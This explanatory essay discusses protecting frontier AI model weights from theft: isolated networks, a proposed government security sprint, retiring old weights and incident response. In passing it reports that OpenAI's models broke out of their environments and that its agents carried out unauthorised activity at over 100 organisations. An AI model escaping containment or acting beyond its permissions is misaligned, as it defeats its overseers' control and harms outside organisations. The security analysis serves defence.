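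Anthropic's plans suggest how much a lab can do sooner. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security, was adding some of the necessary controls to its real systems, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototype mostly tested how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and it didn't include equally strong physical security. Anthropic also aims to make most of a long list of smaller security improvements by 1 July 2027. It thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of that year, possibly before the improvements are complete.

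### A national security sprint

IFP proposes that the US government help pay for and build what the labs can't manage alone. Its "national AI security sprint" would be led from the White House, last two to three years, and cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and joint security operations. American intelligence agencies and military hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Withstanding such an attack would be much better evidence of a lab's security than passing an ordinary commercial test.

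The most relevant part for early hacking models is a set of small, highly secure prototype data centres. They could serve as "emergency" facilities for a model whose need for protection became clear only after it was trained. They could run models but not do their main training, so the next generation, which the thief wants, would still be in an ordinary data centre. Full-scale secure facilities would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars.

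IFP proposes government action because a lab suffers only part of the harm when someone steals from it, and because a lab that spends heavily on security can fall behind competitors that don't. The lab does suffer much of the harm from a repeat theft, but a supplier that lets a thief reach the lab suffers little of it. The case for public money is therefore strongest for the free software and small vendors that many labs use.

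### How long old weights stay dangerous

To prevent repeat theft, a lab needs to guard an old model closely only until free models are at least as good at hacking and the lab and its suppliers have fixed the flaws the old model can find. Free models are about four to seven months behind, so they may match the old model's hacking skills before the lab retires it. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' hacking abilities soon.

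Fixing the flaws could take longer, because many suppliers are slow to repair them. Free models may also stop catching up if Chinese developers withhold their best work. Then a model from 2026 could remain useful to a thief for a year or more after the lab replaces it. If its successor is largely the same model with more training, the old weights could help a thief steal the new ones for as long as the successor is in use.

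Anthropic has pledged to preserve the weights of the models it has released, so it will have a growing number of old models to guard, and one break-in at the archive could expose several generations. If the archive is offline, this should add little to the risk of a stolen model being used for further theft. A retired model no longer serves customers, so the lab can keep the weights encrypted on disks in a vault and require several people to unlock them. The copies on servers and at cloud providers are the greater danger, and the lab should delete them when it withdraws the model. Preserving a released model also doesn't require keeping every unfinished version and every helpful-only copy.

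An old model can stay dangerous in other ways after its hacking skills are out of date. Software patches don't make knowledge that helps someone build a biological weapon any less useful. Free models would have to match the old model on that kind of knowledge too before its developer could safely relax protection of its weights.

### What to do after a suspected theft

A lab that suspects a theft should act as though the thief has the model, because proof may take months or never come. OpenAI already has a similar rule for its own agents. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Someone investigating a possible theft of weights needs similar authority to stop work without first convincing the whole company.

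To protect its next generation of models, the lab should first stop making new copies of the weights, remove access from every account that doesn't need it, and tighten the limits on outgoing data. If the intruder may still be inside, the lab should also move the newest weights to machines with no outside connection, even if this interrupts training.

The lab next has to replace every password, key and other secret that the intruder could have seen, because the thief can use these immediately but may need weeks to get the model running. They include secrets in emails, source code and employees' password vaults, one of which LastPass missed.

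After a theft, the lab should search its systems with its strongest model and the stolen one, looking first for flaws the stolen one can find. The search should cover suppliers' published code and any list of flaws the lab has found but not yet reported. The lab needs suppliers' permission to search their live systems, so it is better to arrange this before a theft.

Suppliers also need a warning with enough detail to act on, such as which flaws to fix and which shared accounts to close. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so warning many suppliers is practical. Warning so many people may alert the thief that the lab has noticed, but suppliers that don't know about the theft have no reason to hurry their repairs. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, recommends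 a permanent organisation through which AI companies could exchange such warnings.

Published plans cover parts of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. In 2024, Anthropic said it planned to set out decoys, including fake model weights, to reveal intruders (Anthropic, 2026). Decoys are especially useful here because no honest employee should need to open them, so an alert would give the lab a strong reason to start the plan. No lab appears to have published a plan for a thief who uses the stolen model to steal from the lab again.

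### Is early protection worth the cost?

Strong security slows research. OpenAI wrote that its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

IFP replies that the government and labs can prepare to reach SL5 quickly without adopting its controls yet, so research needn't slow down until the protection is necessary. This works for buildings and chips, but it doesn't protect a model during the months before the lab decides to adopt the controls. A better reply is that labs need many of these controls anyway. OpenAI paid for its isolated environments because its own models had broken out, so securing them against thieves would add only part of the total cost.

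Another objection is that effort spent on the first hacking models would do more good on later, more valuable ones. The simple model of four generations, with a 10% chance of theft each and a lasting k of 2, supports this. Halving the risk to the first generation prevents

0.05 × 1.27 ≈ 0.064 thefts

By the fourth generation, the chance of theft rises to 12.7%, because an earlier theft may have helped the thief. Halving that chance also prevents about 0.064 thefts. If the harm doubles with each generation, protecting the fourth averts about 0.51 times the harm of a first-generation theft, while protecting the first averts only 0.11 times that harm. In that case, a lab that could protect just one generation should choose the last, even if each theft makes later ones more likely.

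But a lab rarely has to make that choice, because most security work lasts. A separate network or a vetted security team that protects the first hacking model will also protect the fourth. The objection is a good one against temporary measures, such as having people watch a single training run around the clock, and it also applies when two lasting projects compete for the same staff. In May 2026 Anthropic delayed its isolated-network prototype by more than four months so that staff could work on its general list of security improvements, which it thought would bring greater benefits sooner. That was a reasonable decision because many ways into a lab begin with an ordinary weakness.

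Some people think a top state will get the weights whatever the lab does. The Cipher Brief's article mentions experts who believe that commercial products can't currently protect internet-connected systems against states. If a particular state would get the weights regardless, a stolen model can't raise its chance of further theft, so the risk of one theft helping with the next is no reason to guard the first models against that state. That risk is still a reason to guard them against everyone else, including states with skilled hackers but no frontier lab of their own.

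But few labs will face an attacker that is certain to succeed. Against SL4 security, even a leading cyber power would probably have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal one model and another to steal the next.
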